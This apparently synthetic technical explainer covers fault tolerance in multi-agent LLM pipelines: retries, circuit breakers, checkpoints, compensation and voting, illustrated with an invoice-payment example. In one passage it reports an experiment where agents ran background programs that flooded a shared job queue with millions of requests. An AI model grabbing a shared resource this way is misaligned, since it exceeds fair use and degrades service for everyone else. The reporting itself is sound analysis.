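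A retry budget limits retries across all requests. Google gives the example of a program limited to 60 retries per minute. *Retry Budgets* (Oliver, 2016) describes a more generous default in Finagle, a networking library from Twitter, which allows retries for 20% of requests on top of a minimum of ten retries per second. During a complete outage, that default limits a busy client's extra traffic to roughly 20%, whereas three attempts per request would add 200%. An orchestrator could share one such budget among all its subagents.

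### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that sits between a caller and a service, counts recent failures, and stops calls if the service keeps failing. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states.

| State | What happens to a call | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | It goes through to the service | Too many failures within a set period open the breaker |
| Open | It fails at once, without reaching the service | A timer runs out and the breaker becomes half-open |
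| Half-open | A limited number of trial calls go through | Enough successes close the breaker; any failure opens it again |

The half-open state protects a recovering service from a sudden flood of requests. In the sample code from software engineer Martin Fowler's *Circuit Breaker*, one successful trial call closes the breaker, while Microsoft requires a set number of successes in a row.

If the contract search goes down partway through the twelve invoices, the next few checks time out and open the circuit breaker. The remaining checks then fail immediately, so the orchestrator can use a substitute or hold those invoices without waiting for each check to time out.

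Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, objects in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that large services often fail only in part. Suppose the contract database keeps suppliers A to H on one server, and only that server is overloaded. Opening the breaker would also block searches for every other supplier, which would have worked, while leaving it closed would give the overloaded server no relief. A separate breaker for each server would solve the problem, but callers usually have no information about how a service divides its data.

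The Amazon Builders' Library also argues that an open breaker puts the system into an unusual mode that is hard to test and can prolong recovery. Its preferred alternative is a token bucket, in which each retry uses a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) discusses a compromise in which the open breaker blocks only retries and lets every first attempt through. That would suit a pipeline that makes a few calls a minute, since its first attempts are unlikely to overload anything, but each call to a dead service would still wait until its time limit expired.

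### Agents that flood a shared queue

Budgets and breakers only work if every caller uses them, and agents can write programs that don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second, each trying to place its own jobs. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one job for every 20,500 requests.

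These weren't all retries after a fault, but as with retries, each caller improves its own chances by taking up more of a shared service, which is why Amazon's engineers call retries "selfish". Copies of one model also tend to use the same strategy, so if one agent floods a queue, the others probably will too. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new branch of their code the same name.

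Backoff might have helped here. Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, argues that it helps when workers poll a queue and do one job at a time, because a worker that waits sends fewer requests. It doesn't fix a lasting overload from a steady stream of new callers, because waiting only postpones their requests. Anthropic suggests a shared forum in which agents could agree on rules, but the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. A limit that the service enforces seems safer, since it also restrains agents that ignore the rules.

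### How agents respond when their tools fail

How much retries can achieve depends on the mix of faults. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this mix for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents call external tools. They gathered 57,240 threads from 1,774 public code repositories where developers discussed problems or proposed changes. GPT-4o classified each thread by type of failure and persistence, and researchers labelled a sample of 117 by hand. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.93 for type of failure and 0.80 for persistence.

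Most threads didn't describe a failure. Of the 13,824 that did and made clear whether it persisted, 91.3% described a permanent fault, 8.0% an intermittent one and 0.75% a transient one. Retries would help very little with that mix. If 20% of calls failed and 91.3% of those failures were permanent, retries that fixed all the others would still leave 18.3% of calls failing.

The real mix of faults is almost certainly more favourable, because developers report bugs they can reproduce, and few would open a thread about a connection that dropped once and then worked. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat their mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often each fault occurs in operation.

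They then built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and introduces faults drawn from this mix. They tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in three agent frameworks: the planning loop from a benchmark called MCP-Bench, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain. They ran each combination on 25 tasks, three times under each of three conditions: without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with faults. This gave 1,350 runs, and another model scored the results from 0 to 10.

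Faults lowered the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23, but agents still completed 93% of runs, compared with 98% when the injector changed nothing. Among runs that agents completed both with and without faults, the score fell by 57%. Most of the damage was therefore in runs that ended normally, and a timer would not have detected it.

The test doesn't settle whether retries and substitutes help. Once the injector drew a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call in the run, whichever tool the agent chose, so switching tools couldn't help. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, too few to show whether retries work. In many runs, the best an agent could do was report that its tools were broken, and the scoring gave little credit for that. One agent scored zero after explaining that it couldn't reach a map search and offering to try another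 approach.

What the agents did after a failed call varied by framework.

| Framework | Called the same tool again | Switched to another tool | Made no further calls and answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 21% | 68% | 11% |
| LangChain | 24% | 33% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 18% | 33% | 49% |

The MCP-Bench loop prompts the model for a new list of tool calls in every round, which encourages it to switch tools. The other two frameworks end the run as soon as the model writes a reply without a tool call. In all three, the model decides whether to repeat a failed call, and the longest streak was 12 retries of the same failing tool. The model therefore adds a layer of retries that isn't in any configuration file, so the harness has to count the model's calls to limit the total.

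Iannillo and colleagues also examined the larger model's written reasoning in the MCP-Bench framework. They found no case in which it worked out whether a fault was permanent. It typically guessed that it had used a wrong parameter, then tried a small variation or a similar tool. They conclude that agents treat every failure as potentially transient. This conclusion fits the MCP-Bench runs better than the other runs, in which agents stopped calling tools after nearly half of the failures.

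The larger and smaller models kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, although the confidence interval is wide enough to hide a modest difference in either direction. The framework may matter more, but the evidence is only suggestive. Faults lowered scores by 0.93 points more with MCP-Bench than with LangChain, and by 0.84 points more with the OpenAI framework than with LangChain. The first difference is barely significant and the second is not significant. MCP-Bench agents also made more tool calls and so ran into more faults. Both models are open-weight and from the same family, so these results can't show how today's strongest models would behave.

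Some agents relied on memory instead of a tool. When a conference search failed, one agent answered from what it already knew and scored 9.4. Another did its unit conversions without calling the converter and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Conversion factors don't change, so recalling them carries little risk, but a valve price filled in from memory could lead to a wrong payment.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

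*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) proposes an orchestrator that classifies each failure, applies a remedy for that class and checks the result before continuing. Every remedy uses up part of a budget with separate limits for retries, substitutions, replanning, time and cost.

| Failure | First remedies | When to stop or escalate |
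|---|---|---|
| Timeout or unavailable tool | Retry with backoff, use an equivalent tool or plan around it | Timeouts continue or no substitute exists |
| Invalid arguments | Repair the arguments | The tool keeps rejecting them |
| Malformed or incomplete output | Request a corrected version or use another tool | The output is still invalid |
| Wrong tool | Replan the step with a different tool | The agent keeps choosing badly |
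| Outdated or missing context | Search again or try another source | The evidence is still insufficient |
| Contradictory evidence | Consult an independent source or ask for clarification | The conflict outlasts the budget |
| Unsupported answer | Find evidence and write a new answer | The answer still fails the check |
| Loop without progress | End the loop and replan from a stable point | The budget runs out |

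The orchestrator uses small repairs where possible because full replanning can discard finished work. A substitute tool must return the same kind of information as the original, respect the same permissions and have compatible side effects. In the payment pipeline, an old copy of the contract archive would be a bad substitute because it lacks the latest amendments, even though it would answer every search without an error.

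The main experiment used 100 synthetic tasks with simulated tools, six fault rates and three repetitions. Self-healing completed 98.8% of runs correctly, compared with 94.5% for retries alone and 93.8% for full replanning. Retries alone used the fewest calls, averaging 2.24 per run, compared with 3.25 for self-healing and 3.63 for replanning. In a separate comparison, removing the diagnosis lowered self-healing's success rate from 99.3% to 95.7%.

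Suresh Babu and Agrawal also gave all three methods the same number of recovery attempts, to test whether self-healing did better only because it made more attempts.

| Method | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-healing | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 100.0% |
| Full replanning | 88.2% | 94.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Retries alone | 85.3% | 93.8% | 96.7% | 99.2% |

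Diagnosis helped most when the orchestrator had only one attempt. With five attempts, plain retries did almost as well, which would be impossible if many of the faults were permanent. The benchmark draws faults afresh for each recovery attempt, so even outdated data or a changed format can disappear on a retry. MCP-Injector assumed nearly the opposite, and real pipelines probably fall between the two. More permanent faults would make diagnosis more useful, but only where there is a remedy other than retrying. Among runs with an unavailable tool, self-healing succeeded in 75.3%, its lowest rate for any type of fault, and retries alone succeeded in 64.4%.

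The researchers designed the tasks, the faults and the remedies themselves, so the remedies may fit the benchmark unusually well. The main experiment simulated the agent's behaviour instead of using a live language model. In a smaller test with a live model, retries alone, full replanning and self-healing each completed all 30 runs, so this test provides no evidence that diagnosis beats simple retries when a real model makes the calls.

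## Saving progress, resuming and undoing in current agent frameworks

Retries only help while the program that makes them is still running. If the whole pipeline crashes, it has to restart from a checkpoint, which is a saved record of the run's state. For agents, that state includes the conversation so far, the results subagents have returned and the next step to take. Restoring a checkpoint recovers the pipeline's own memory but doesn't undo actions outside it, such as a bank transfer. Crashes just after such an action are therefore the hardest to recover from.

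### A crash between paying and recording

Suppose the pipeline has checked invoice 2231 and found that the company owes €11,780. The payment subagent calls its payment tool, the harness sends the order, and the bank moves the money and replies with a transaction number. The machine loses power before the harness saves the reply, and someone restarts the pipeline an hour later.

| What the pipeline saves | What it finds on restart | What it does |
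|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An unpaid invoice | Reads and checks the invoice again, then pays a second time |
| A checkpoint after each finished step | A checked invoice that is ready to pay | Pays a second time |
| An event log with an entry before each action | An order that it started but never finished | Asks the bank before sending anything |
| An event log and an idempotency key | The same unfinished order, with its key | Sends the order again with the same key, and the bank returns the original transaction number |

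The checkpoint saves the cost of reading and checking the invoice twice, but it doesn't prevent the double payment.

An event log is a running list of what the harness has started and finished. The harness writes an entry before contacting the bank, so the restarted pipeline can distinguish an order that may have gone out from one that certainly hasn't, though only the bank can confirm whether the money moved.

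An idempotency key is a unique label on a request that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat. The harness should create and save the key before the first attempt, since a model that rewrites the request may not produce the same key. If the company pays an invoice in two instalments, a key built only from the supplier and invoice number would block the second payment. A random key, saved once for each intended payment, avoids this.

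In pseudocode, the payment step looks like this:

```
if the log has a result for this payment: return it
if the log has an unfinished entry for this payment:
    ask the bank whether it has an order with the logged key
    if it does: log the bank's answer and return it
else:
    create a key and log it with the account and amount
send the order with the logged key
log the bank's answer and return it
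```

If the bank finds no order, the pipeline sends it again. The first order may still be on its way, so resending is safe only because of the key. If the bank didn't support keys, or had discarded its old ones before the run resumed, the pipeline would have to hold the payment until a person had looked into it.

Compensation is an action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. It would be the remedy if the pipeline had already paid twice. For a bank transfer, it usually means asking the supplier to return the money, which can take days and may not work. It also requires the transaction number, which the pipeline would first have to get from the bank because the crash destroyed its only copy.

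### Why a replay must reuse the model's recorded outputs

Durable-execution engines, such as Temporal, restore a whole program from an event log that records the result of every finished step. After a crash, the engine reruns the orchestration code from the first line, but it returns the recorded result of each finished step instead of repeating the step. The code soon reaches the point of the crash with the same values in memory and continues from there.

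Replay only works if the code takes the same steps the second time. Suppose the orchestrator's model scheduled invoice 2231 to be paid before 2232, and the log contains both results. If the replay called the model again, the model might put 2232 first, and the code's requests would no longer match the log. At best the engine would detect the mismatch and stop, and at worst it would attach one invoice's transaction number to the other.

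Recording the model's decision as the result of a step lets a replay reuse that decision instead of calling the model again, which might produce a different one. When *MAESTRO* ran multi-agent systems repeatedly, the same agents tended to interact, but the order of their calls changed between runs.

The rule applies to finished steps. An unfinished step has no recorded output, so the model has to generate one. If a step failed because the model wrote something wrong, replaying the same text would repeat the failure.

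Durable execution doesn't remove the danger in the payment example. If the bank moves the money but the engine doesn't record the reply, the engine treats the payment as unfinished and may send it again, so the order still needs a key. The engine also can't restore anything it didn't record. In Temporal's integration with Google's Agent Development Kit, a worker process can hold a tool's session in its memory. If that process dies, Temporal can't recreate the session and passes an error to the caller.

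Updating the code in the middle of a run can cause the same mismatch as a changed decision. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes this deployment problem for a product in which a lead agent sends out subagents to search for information. The agents run almost continuously, so some are always partway through a task when Anthropic releases an update. To avoid breaking those runs, Anthropic uses what it calls a rainbow deployment, keeping the old and new versions running side by side while it gradually moves traffic to the new one.

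### How Anthropic's research system recovers

Restarting a long research run from the beginning is expensive and frustrates users, so Anthropic built its system to resume from where the agent was when the error occurred. The system uses retries and regular checkpoints. It also tells the agent when a tool is failing and lets it adapt, which Anthropic says works "surprisingly well".

The agents also save progress in a form that a model can use. They summarise each finished phase and store the essentials, such as the research plan, outside the context window. When an agent runs out of context, it can retrieve the plan or start a new subagent with a clean context. Subagents can write their results to external storage and return only a reference, which keeps long reports from losing detail as they pass through the lead agent. Finished work should also survive this way if the lead agent fails.

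Anthropic acknowledged that the lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish, so a single slow search could hold up the whole run.

The account gives no figures on how often runs recover, and it comes from a task where recovery mistakes are cheap. A repeated search wastes some money, while a repeated payment can cost €11,780. Telling the agent about a failing tool may also not work everywhere. Agents in the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues could see their tools' errors and still did badly. Switching tools couldn't help them, though, whereas a research agent that loses one search tool can often find the same facts through another.

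### What three frameworks save and what they leave to developers

LangChain's LangGraph arranges agents and ordinary functions as nodes in a graph and runs them in supersteps. In each superstep, all the nodes that are ready run in parallel. Microsoft Agent Framework also uses supersteps. The OpenAI Agents SDK instead runs a loop of model calls, tool calls and handoffs until a model gives a final answer.

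| | LangGraph | OpenAI Agents SDK | Microsoft Agent Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of documentation | June to December 2026 | February 2026, with later release notes | April and May 2026 |
| Default | No checkpoints; no retries of a failed node | No stored history; two retries of a failed model request; a limit of ten turns | No checkpoints |
| Option: save progress | The graph's state after each superstep, and each node's output as it finishes | Conversation history in a session; the state of a paused run | The workflow's state after each superstep |
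| Option: resume after a crash | Call the graph with empty input and the same thread ID | Use an integration with Temporal, Restate or DBOS | Load a checkpoint into the same run or a new one |
| Option: pause for approval | Yes; the paused node later restarts from its beginning | Yes; the run returns a state to resume from | Yes; before a tool call that the developer has marked |
| Developer's own code | Handlers that reverse actions; persistent storage | Storage for paused runs; a response to the turn limit | Methods that save and load each custom component's data |

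In LangGraph, a subagent can be a smaller graph inside one node. According to LangChain's *Fault tolerance*, an error that the smaller graph doesn't handle passes to the node that contains it. The developer can give that node an error handler, which updates the state and determines where the run goes next. Without a handler, the error passes further up and can end the run.

The handler does little by itself. In LangChain's own example, a function called `charge_payment` times out, and the handler sets the status to "compensated" and moves on without contacting the payment service. The example is only meant to show the routing, but a developer who copied it could record a refund that never happened.

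OpenAI has made its SDK more tolerant of one kind of failure and stricter about another. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* explains that, since version 0.8.0, a failing local MCP tool can by default return an error message to the model instead of ending the run. Developers who want the run to stop have to switch this off. The change suits an agent with another way to do its task, but it also lets the model ignore the error and answer anyway. According to the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.15.0*, the SDK now raises an explicit error when a model refuses a request. Previously, it treated the refusal as empty text or, if the answer needed a set format, kept looping until it hit the turn limit. An orchestrator could therefore have mistaken a refusal to search for a search that found nothing.

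Exceeding the turn limit, which Tessl gives as ten by default, also raises an error. OpenAI's *Running agents* shows how to replace that error with a message that the agent couldn't finish. The message is returned as an ordinary final answer, so an orchestrator written in code must recognise it as a failure.

LangGraph retries a node only if the developer gives it a retry policy. By default, the policy allows three attempts, with waits that start at half a second and double each time, plus jitter. For errors from common web libraries, it retries only status codes in the 500s, so it does not retry rate-limit errors (429), which Google Cloud recommends retrying.

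The policy does retry timeouts, which is more worrying for payments. When a node times out, LangGraph discards anything the attempt wrote to the graph's state and starts the node again. This is fine for a contract search, but for a payment it can erase the pipeline's only record of an order the bank has already carried out, and then send a second order.

The OpenAI Agents SDK added optional retries of model calls in version 0.12.0, according to NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.12.0*. But the underlying OpenAI library already retries up to twice by default, according to a guide hosted by Mintlify. A developer who sets three attempts in the SDK should check that the library doesn't also retry each one twice, which could produce nine requests.

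Frameworks differ in when they save progress. Suppose a pipeline runs twelve contract checks in parallel and crashes when eleven have finished. LangGraph saves each node's output as it finishes, so the resumed run repeats only the twelfth check. Microsoft's framework saves a checkpoint only when every component in the superstep has finished, so it would return to the previous checkpoint and repeat all twelve. In May, Microsoft (2026) announced a newer option that saves progress automatically after each step and can spread a workflow over several machines.

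LangGraph doesn't necessarily wait for a save to finish before it continues. LangChain's *Checkpointers*, which covers the JavaScript version, describes three modes. "Exit" saves only when the run ends, so a crash loses everything since the start. "Async" saves while the next step is already running. Even in "sync", the most durable mode, the next step can begin before the save has finished. On a new thread (LangGraph's term for a saved sequence of runs), the first step can run before any checkpoint exists, and a crash then leaves no sign that the run started. LangChain suggests recording the request in a separate database first. The log entry for a payment should go in such a database too, and the harness should wait for the database to confirm the entry before it contacts the bank.

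LangChain warns that its in-memory checkpoints disappear when the process restarts, and Microsoft recommends its in-memory storage only for tests, demonstrations and short workflows. In Microsoft's framework, developers must write methods that save and restore the data inside each custom component. The sample code loads an empty list if the saved messages are missing, so a component whose developer forgot to save them could resume without its history and without an error.

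To resume a run in LangGraph, the caller has to supply the same thread ID and empty input. New input starts the graph from its entry point with the old results still in its state. For example, if someone in accounts resubmitted "pay today's invoices" after a crash, the batch would start over.

Pausing for approval can cause a similar problem. When the person answers, LangGraph reruns the paused node from the beginning, so a node that sent a payment before asking a question would send it again. The developer can avoid this by having the node ask first or by putting the payment in a separate node.

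OpenAI's SDK returns a saved state when a tool call needs approval, and OpenAI advises developers to resume from that state rather than treat the approver's answer as a new request. OpenAI's *Results and state* adds that the final answer may be empty because the run isn't over, so an orchestrator shouldn't read it as a result. According to *人机协作*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide to human approval, a request from a nested subagent appears on the outermost run. The approver therefore doesn't have to know which subagent asked. Chaganti (2026), an engineer who writes about Microsoft's framework, describes a similar pause there before sensitive tool calls, which lasts until someone explicitly approves.

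Developers can also leave storage to a provider. In the Agents API, OpenAI runs the agent and saves its configuration and each turn, whereas applications that use the Agents SDK keep their own state. The hosted version takes much less work, but in an outage like the one on 4 December 2026, a customer may lose access to both the agent and its saved progress.

### Undoing finished actions with Robust Agent Compensation

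According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), agent frameworks offer limited help with reversing actions. The paper proposes an add-on based on the saga, a database pattern from 1987 in which every step of a long transaction has a matching step that reverses it. In ordinary software, developers can write out the steps and their reversals in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so RAC uses a log of the agent's actions to determine what to reverse.

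RAC intercepts every tool call and, before it runs, logs the tool, its arguments and the status "pending". After the call runs, RAC adds the result and changes the status to "completed" or "failed". If a call fails, RAC retries it unless the error looks permanent, and then asks a language model to find an alternative tool. If neither works, RAC reverses the completed actions, starting with the most recent, because later actions may depend on earlier ones. It then updates the agent's context with a report of what happened, and the agent continues from there.

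To undo a flight booking, RAC needs two facts: that `cancel_flight` reverses `book_flight`, and that the cancellation requires the confirmation number from the booking. The developer can supply these in the agent's configuration. The tool's maker can also name the reversing tool in its MCP description, where any agent that uses the tool can find it. Otherwise, a language model works them out. In most of Perera and colleagues' tests, RAC relied on a model for both facts, although they call RAC deterministic and criticise an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a model in the same way.

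The tests compared RAC with three alternatives: a plain LangGraph agent, the same agent with recovery instructions in its prompt, and SagaLLM, which plans the whole task in advance. SagaLLM's published code failed when the researchers ran it, so they used their own modified version. Most tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three runs per task.

On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, the plain agent succeeded in 82% of airline tasks, 90% of retail tasks and 45% of telecom tasks. RAC succeeded in 97%, 100% and 99%, and SagaLLM in 97%, 98% and 100%. The benchmark also counts a task as successful if the agent hands it to a person without leaving unwanted effects. In telecom, SagaLLM completed only 2% of tasks and handed over nearly all the rest, while RAC completed 99%. RAC used about 176,000 tokens per telecom task, compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

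The researchers then added three tasks with failures that the prompt didn't mention, and ran them with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and a stronger model, GPT-5.4. Each cell shows the number of successful runs out of three, first with Gemini and then with GPT-5.4.

| Task | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines fail temporarily, and retrying works | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
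| Machines fail permanently, and the agent must stop cleanly | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails, and the agent must cancel the other two | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

The flight task tests undoing most directly, and RAC failed all three runs of it with the stronger model. Perera and colleagues attribute such declines to hallucination. Three runs are too few to tell whether GPT-5.4 is really worse at this task, but the result gives little support for relying on RAC to undo several actions. When machines failed permanently, the stronger model did as well without RAC as with it.

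According to the paper's summary, on complex problems RAC is 1.5 to 8 times better than LLM-based recovery methods in both time and tokens. That holds for the temporary machine failures, where RAC used about 9,000 tokens and SagaLLM 71,000. On the flight task, RAC was faster but used twice as many tokens, 189,000 compared with 95,000. The paper also reports conflicting scores for RAC with Gemini on one of the easier planning tasks, with three out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

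The flight task's criterion for success is also questionable. The three people's flights are unrelated, yet the agent passes only if it cancels the two bookings that worked. RAC likewise always reverses everything. In the payment pipeline, that would mean asking eleven suppliers to return correct payments because the twelfth payment had failed. A developer could avoid this by giving each invoice its own run and log.

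Irreversible actions are a bigger problem. If RAC finds no reversing tool for an action, it treats the action as having had no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this simplification because raising an error would block harmless actions such as printing text. They leave better solutions, such as asking the user, to future work. But RAC would also skip an email telling a supplier that payment is on its way, because no tool can reverse it, and continue the rollback. It would be safer to treat every unlabelled action as irreversible and have developers mark the harmless ones. The harness could then delay irreversible actions until everything they depend on had succeeded, or ask for approval first.

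RAC's published pseudocode has two further gaps that matter for payments. It retries errors that look temporary without checking whether a repeat is safe, so a payment that timed out could go out twice. If one reversal fails, the rollback ends with an error report and leaves the earlier actions in place, so a person would have to finish the rollback from the log.

### When the saved state is wrong

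All of these methods rely on the saved state being correct. Suppose the contract checker misses the spring amendment, and the pipeline saves the false match and then crashes. It resumes as designed, skips the contract check because it has already finished, and overpays. A fresh start might have repeated the error, since the amendment would still be missing from the index. But if the subagent had misread a number instead, running the check again could have corrected the mistake, while resuming from the checkpoint preserves it.

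Going back to the latest checkpoint often won't help. Wang and colleagues found that errors tend to enter early and surface about two thirds of a run later. In a 100-step run with a checkpoint after each step, roughly 66 checkpoints would contain the error, and the last good one would be near the beginning. LangChain recommends deleting old checkpoints from time to time to limit storage, but a short retention period could remove every clean checkpoint.

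Even if the operator finds a clean checkpoint, replaying from it is risky because LangGraph repeats every model call and API request that comes after it, including any payment. Restoring the checkpoint returns the pipeline's memory to a time before the payment but doesn't remove the payment from the bank's records. Before replaying, the operator has to use the event log to find every outside action since the checkpoint and decide which to reverse.

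A developer can also edit the saved state in LangGraph by adding a corrected value as a new checkpoint. However, some fields are set up to collect values in a list, and for these LangGraph adds the correction without removing the original. An agent that reads the list would find both the old valve price and the new one, with nothing to indicate which is right.

Someone could also change a checkpoint on purpose. Microsoft tells developers to treat checkpoint storage as trusted, private infrastructure and never to load files that may have been tampered with. By default, its file and database storage accept only approved data types, to stop an altered checkpoint from running hidden code. This restriction doesn't prevent someone from changing a value, such as an amount, to a false one of the same type.

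A framework can verify that a checkpoint loads, but not that the subagent checked the contract correctly. That requires a separate review of the subagent's work, preferably before the pipeline saves the result. Saving the evidence along with the conclusion also helps. If the checkpoint for invoice 2231 names the contract version the subagent used, and someone later finds the missing amendment, the company can search its records for every payment that relied on the old price.

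## Running several agents on one step and voting

An orchestrator can catch a misread contract price through replication, which means running several contract checkers on the same invoice and comparing their answers. Under majority voting, the orchestrator accepts an answer if more than half of the checkers give it. The pipeline should replicate only the check and use a single payment subagent, because five payment subagents could pay the supplier five times.

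Voting can expose silent failures that a timer or format check would miss, because a wrong answer stands out when other agents disagree with it. Voting fails when all the agents make the same mistake.

### Majorities and margins

Suppose each checker is right with probability $p = 0.9$ and the checkers make their mistakes independently. As a worst case, suppose also that all the wrong checkers give the same wrong answer. Three checkers produce a correct majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

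$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.$$

With five checkers, at least three must be right:

$$p^5 + 5p^4(1-p) + 10p^3(1-p)^2 = 0.590 + 0.328 + 0.073 = 0.991.$$

Three checkers therefore reduce the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and five reduce it to 0.9%.

A fixed panel of five spends five calls even on an easy invoice. The orchestrator can instead keep asking for votes until one answer leads by a set margin $k$. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by $k$ has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has $k$ more right votes than wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

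$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

If voting stops once one answer leads by three votes, accuracy rises from 90% for a single call to 99.86%, using 3.7 calls on average. This is more accurate than a fixed panel of five and uses fewer calls on average.

### What shared mistakes do to the vote

Now suppose the checkers share half of their 10% error. On 5% of invoices they are all wrong together, perhaps because an amendment is missing from the index they all search. On the other 95%, each checker errs independently at a rate of $0.05/0.95$, or 5.3%, which keeps its overall accuracy at 90%. A majority of five is right on 99.87% of those other invoices, so its overall accuracy is

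$$0.95 \times 0.9987 = 0.949.$$

| Voting rule | Average calls if errors are independent | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with half the error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 3 | 97.2% | 94.2% |
| Majority of five | 5 | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| First answer to lead by two | 2.4 | 98.8% | 94.7% |
| First answer to lead by three | 3.7 | 99.86% | 94.98% |

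No number of checkers can exceed 95%, because on the remaining invoices every new vote repeats the same mistake.

Researchers often express this loss as an effective number of independent votes. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' errors, $n$ agents provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studied repeated attempts at competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth only 2.6 independent votes. In the invoice example the correlation is 0.47, so five checkers are worth 1.7 votes, and even a thousand would be worth only 2.1.

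Real agents rarely divide their errors so neatly into shared and independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a smoother model, in which a common influence makes all the agents more or less likely to err on a given question. As the number of agents grows, the majority's error rate approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is each agent's accuracy, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\rho$ is the strength of the common influence, from 0 to 1. With 90% accuracy and $\rho = 0.5$, an error of 3.5% remains however many agents vote.

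According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy ceiling for voting over repeated samples from a single model is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, a large vote will get it right when the mistakes are scattered over many answers, but wrong when the mistakes are all the same answer.

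### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting system for business tasks. The system is named after a manufacturing standard of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

A planner splits the task into atomic actions, each with a single correct answer that someone could check. Small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together carry out each action five times. Because correct answers may be worded differently, the system groups answers with similar embeddings. The largest group wins if it has at least 60% of the votes. Otherwise the system adds four votes at a time, up to a total of 13. A language model then picks the best answer from the winning group.

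One case study closely resembles the payment pipeline. To check a $47,832.15 invoice against a contract, the system split the work into eight actions. In one action, an agent added up a column incorrectly and the others outvoted it. The system found an overcharge of $234.18.

The paper's main result is 3.4 errors per million actions, compared with 50,000 for a single small model. But its appendix derives these rates from the formula for independent votes, assuming a 5% error rate per agent, and the paper does not give the number of test runs. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take almost 900,000 actions without an error.

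For 13 independent voters, the formula gives about 1.0 error per million, so 3.4 is the target rather than the formula's output. More importantly, the system requests extra votes only when no answer reaches the 60% threshold in the first five. Three matching wrong votes are therefore enough for it to accept a wrong answer, with no later votes to correct it. By the same formula, this would happen about 1,160 times per million.

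Correlated errors make the result even less plausible. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between models from different companies. At that correlation, their own formula gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. They state that the design could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but their formula guarantees that 13 agents will meet the standard only if the correlation is below about 0.00005.

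The paper's system needed extra votes on about 11% of actions, whereas independent errors at a rate of 5% would trigger them on about 0.1%. Either mistakes cluster on difficult actions or the system sometimes counts equivalent answers as different. Five parallel calls took about 47% longer than one, because the system has to wait for the slowest. The paper also reports an 80% cost reduction compared with expensive reasoning models. The saving depends on which model is used for comparison, since five calls to one model cost as much as a single call to a model five times the price.

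### MAKER's million steps

MAKER provides much stronger evidence, though for a much narrower task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

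Each agent makes a single move. It receives the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position, and it returns its move and the resulting position. MAKER collects answers until one leads by three votes. It discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. In the experiment, answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

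MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model. A single agent with an error rate of 0.1% per move would have practically no chance. At the same error rate, the formula predicts a success rate of about 99.9% with a lead of three votes, if errors are independent. The run needed at least 3.1 million model calls, three for each move.

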